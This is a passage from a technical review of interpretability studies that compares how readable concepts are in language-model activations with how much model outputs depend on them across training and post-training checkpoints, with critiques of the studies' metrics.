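*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. It covered six model sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and four kinds of task, for 192 combinations in all. In one kind of task, the prompt contains distracting cues. In another, the right answer conflicts with one the model tends to give.

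Xun calls a variable readable if a linear probe decodes it above chance. It is causal if adding the probe's direction to the activation changes the answer score by more than random directions of the same length do. The answer score is the right token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. Let $e$ be the average change in this score after adding the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Xun computes

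$$z = \frac{e - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{write-in} = \frac{e}{C},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of random directions. $C$, the headroom, is the typical size of the activation's component along the probe's direction before the push. Write-in is therefore the push achieved per unit of expression.

The probes scored at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 on, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The model's own answer scores took much longer to reflect the right answer, and steering rarely had a clear effect:

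| Training step | Answer score, 2.8 billion parameters | Steering, $z$ | Answer score, 12 billion parameters | Steering, $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.534 | −2.68 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 8,000 | 0.621 | −0.91 | 0.561 | +2.49 |
| 32,000 | 0.791 | +0.72 | 0.752 | +1.04 |
| 143,000 | 0.968 | −0.56 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, $z$ was between −2 and 2. Chance alone would put about two outside that range. Four of the five exceptions came in the first 2,000 steps and were negative, meaning that pushing towards the right answer made that answer less likely. The only positive exception, in the largest model at step 8,000, was gone by step 16,000.

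Xun also recorded a noise floor, the typical size of a random direction's effect, and treats any smaller effect as unresolved. The floor rises from 0.004 in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest. No probe direction had an effect above 0.016, which is below the floor in the two largest models. (Xun says the three largest, but the floor at 2.8 billion parameters is 0.012.) The one positive result is also unresolved by this rule.

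Xun concludes that the models represent the variable more and more strongly in their activations while the output depends on it less and less. In the largest model, headroom grew from 0.038 to 2.16, yet write-in at the last checkpoint was only 0.108%. But write-in divides the effect of a push by headroom, and the push always has length 1, so write-in falls as headroom grows even if the output stays just as sensitive. If a push of length 1 always changed the score by 0.002, write-in would fall from about 5% to 0.09%, while the ordinary contribution of the component, roughly its size times the effect per unit of length, would grow 57-fold. An estimate of how much the variable matters should multiply by headroom instead, though the measured effects are tiny either way.

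The table suggests a different explanation for the failed steering. At step 1,000, the answer scores barely reflect the right answer, so there is almost no effect for any concept to mediate. By step 143,000, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's scores separate right from wrong very well, so the information reaches the output, probably through other directions or other places in the network. The late failures are therefore stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the probe's direction than that it doesn't use the concept. The early probe scores also need checking, because Darade and Thorat could read some quantities from networks with random weights. A probe on the untrained Pythia models would show how much of the 0.990 score is due to training.

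### What the rules fixed in advance decided

Xun fixed the measures, thresholds and decision rules before collecting the main data. One rule tested whether the starting point of development in a unit, meaning one of the 192 combinations, shifts with model size. The slope was +0.24 with a 95% interval from −0.60 to +0.87, so the result was indeterminate. Another rule took a majority vote across model sizes on whether a measure of developmental progress rises or falls over training. Three sizes had slopes reliably below zero and three were indeterminate, so there was no majority. One of the three negative slopes barely met the criterion, because its interval ended $5.8 \times 10^{-12}$ below zero. Of the 191 units with a defined development index, 66 moved backwards.

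The claim that models read before they write rests on a count of 11 out of 11 units. That count is almost true by definition, because it includes only the units whose milestones came in the expected order, and these make up only 6% of the 192. Xun reports no unit with the opposite order, which is better evidence, but steering can hardly come first if it almost never works. A repeat on two sizes of another model family, OLMo 2, gave a result in the same direction, but under the rules a repeat with fewer than three sizes could be rated "weak" at best.

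The paper's probe scores are also inconsistent. The lowest test score was 0.982, yet the development and test scores supposedly differed by more than 0.1 in three units. These can't both be true of the same scores, because no score can exceed 1.

### Mediators that change while accuracy stays level

A more direct approach is to estimate indirect effects at each checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) does this for grammatical agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". The researchers used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once, so that one list of features describes them all. For each feature, they estimated how much less likely the right answer would become at each checkpoint if the feature were set to zero. They then divided each estimate by the sum across all checkpoints, ignoring signs.

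The one-billion-parameter Pythia model went from near chance to over 90% accuracy by 4 billion tokens of training and stayed level until the end, at 286 billion, but its important features kept changing. For one feature that detects plural nouns describing people, 2% of the effect summed over three checkpoints came at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at the end. For a feature that detects prepositions, 99% came at the end. Early features tended to detect particular word fragments, and later ones grammatical classes.

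These percentages compare checkpoints with each other, so they do not measure the proportion of an effect that the features mediate. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated the effects from gradients and labelled the features by hand. Still, a model's accuracy can clearly stay constant while the intermediate features it uses change.

### How a network learns to bind names to attributes

A network can also answer correctly before its answers depend on the expected mediator. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on prompts with the same structure as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The prompts used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the network had to get the answer from the prompt. One way to do this is to assign each pair a slot, first or second, retrieve the slot of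 the final name, and then retrieve the attribute in that slot.

Li and Webb tested the two stages separately. In both tests, they took a head's output from the prompt "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice", whose answer is "friendly", and patched it in at the last token of another prompt.

| What the head might carry | Prompt that receives the patch | Ordinary answer | Answer if the head carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
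| The slot, "first" | Bob tall Alice friendly Alice | friendly | tall |
| The attribute, "friendly" | Alice tall Bob friendly Alice | tall | friendly |

The first test keeps the correct answer the same and changes only the slot, so patching a head that carries the finished answer would have no effect. In a 12-layer transformer, the effect was concentrated in two heads of the first layer. The second test keeps the slot the same and changes the attribute, and the effect was spread over heads in the third to seventh layers. Li and Webb patched the heads one at a time, so redundancy among them could hide part of the effect.

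They found that whether the mechanism appears depends on the variety of the training data. They swapped the average activations for the two slots and counted how often the answer changed to the other attribute. This happened in 23% of cases after training with a vocabulary of five tokens, and in nearly all cases with larger vocabularies. When each token appeared only as a name or only as an attribute during training, and these roles were then reversed, the rate fell from 100% to 44%. A plain network of MLP layers without attention also reached 100%, so the mechanism doesn't require attention, although nobody yet knows how such a network implements it.

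The evidence on timing comes from their other task, in which the network sees a pattern such as ABA or ABB and has to complete a new example of it. With a vocabulary of 500 tokens or more, swapping the rule changed nearly every answer by the time accuracy reached 95%. With 50 tokens, the swap changed no answers at that point and began to change them only after about 6.5 times as many steps. Li and Webb think that a small vocabulary lets the network first learn a shortcut from token statistics. A much smaller network showed no delay, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to learn the shortcut.

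Xun's larger models likewise learned to separate right answers from wrong ones without steering becoming reliably effective. But the delay in Li and Webb's network doesn't settle whether representation comes before use, because the rule may not have been readable during that time.

### Post-training and the reading out of a judgment

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Post-training turns a model trained on general text into an assistant in several stages. For three of the models, the developers had also released checkpoints after each stage, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations.

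The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and whether statements were true. Laubrock scored both the probes and the answers by sensitivity,

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC}),$$

where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and $z$ converts this chance to a position on the standard normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 is guessing, 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 76%, and a negative value means that the scores are in the wrong order. The criterion, $c$, measures a general preference for one answer. A model that calls everything human has an extreme criterion, but that alone can't make its sensitivity negative, because the preference shifts all texts equally.

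The probes separated the texts well by authorship (median $d'$ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries), but many answers had a $d'$ near or below zero. Post-training lowered the $d'$ of the answers by an average of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Simple word counts separated the texts as well as the probes did, so the information that the probes detected but the answers did not reflect was mostly ordinary style.

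Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", went the other way. The maximum possible $d'$ was 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, finished | Answer, base | Answer, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
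| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

This is the clearest case here of a concept that could be read from models before their answers reflected it. However, two of the six base models already answered perfectly, and the two Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on "True" and "False".

To test whether the representation had changed, Laubrock trained probes on one checkpoint and tested them on the other. For authorship, probes on the tokens of the text lost at most 0.15 in $d'$ on average at any depth. Probes at the last token, where the answer forms, lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Many of the text probes had the maximum score, which can hide a loss, but the chat probes scored below the maximum and still lost at most 0.16.

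Laubrock then patched activations between checkpoints running on the same prompt. This is a mediation analysis in which the cause is a stage of training instead of a change of prompt. In OLMo 2, patching the fine-tuned model's activations for the negated statement into the base model at layer 12 raised $d'$ from 0.34 to 2.59, which is 82% of the difference between the base model and the fine-tuned model (3.09). In Apertus, the same patch transferred at most 23% of the difference at any layer, while patching the tokens after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10. Fine-tuning had therefore changed OLMo 2's representation of the statement in a way that affected the answer, but a probe at the last token didn't show the change because its accuracy was perfect both before and after.

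Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Sensitivity on separate newspaper articles rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 after training with random labels. On chat messages it fell to −0.58, because the features that mark AI-written news tend to mark human-written chats. Probe results on the text tokens changed very little. The model's answers had come to follow a signal that the base model already represented, even on chat messages, where that signal tended to give the wrong answer.

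### Applying a result to another checkpoint

Suppose that at one checkpoint the spider prompt has a total effect of −8, of which −6, or 75%, passes through the animal. At a later checkpoint, the indirect effect might still be −6 while the total effect has grown to −12, because the model has also learned a direct association between webs and 8. The share would then be 50%, although the model uses the animal just as much. A researcher therefore has to measure both effects at each checkpoint. The concept direction also has to be tested again, since Laubrock's results suggest that a direction from the prompt's own tokens may transfer well while one from the last token does not.

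A model's general method seems to last longer than the components that carry it out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a 2024 study that followed the circuit for the John and Mary sentences through 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training. The algorithm stayed stable while components joined and left the circuit. Some components reverse their role. According to *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), copying the repeated name already harms the answer early in training, when the computation that later suppresses it is still weak. The final checkpoint shows little of this.

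Post-training may preserve more of a model's existing mechanisms. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that the attention heads that make models follow hints in multiple-choice questions exist before post-training, and that post-training changes when and how strongly they act. Swapping the attention weights of six middle layers between two late checkpoints moved each checkpoint's behaviour most of the way to the other's. The experiment covered one such pair from each of two developers' training pipelines.

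Results are less likely to transfer between models that were trained separately. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested the John and Mary task in three models with about a billion active or total parameters, all of which solved it almost perfectly. The most important heads were of a different kind in each model. The paper recommends repeating the whole search on a new model instead of looking for the heads that mattered in an old one.

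No study here follows one concept through pretraining with matched counterfactual prompts and measures, at every checkpoint, how readable the concept is and what share of the effect it carries. Xun comes closest in coverage but steers along only one kind of direction. Li and Webb patch more precisely, but in small networks trained on artificial sequences. Laubrock's patching between checkpoints covers two models for authorship and four for negation, and only the negation results use data that others can obtain. Together, these studies make it plausible that models often represent information before they use it properly, but they don't establish a general order. None tested a model with more than 14 billion parameters.
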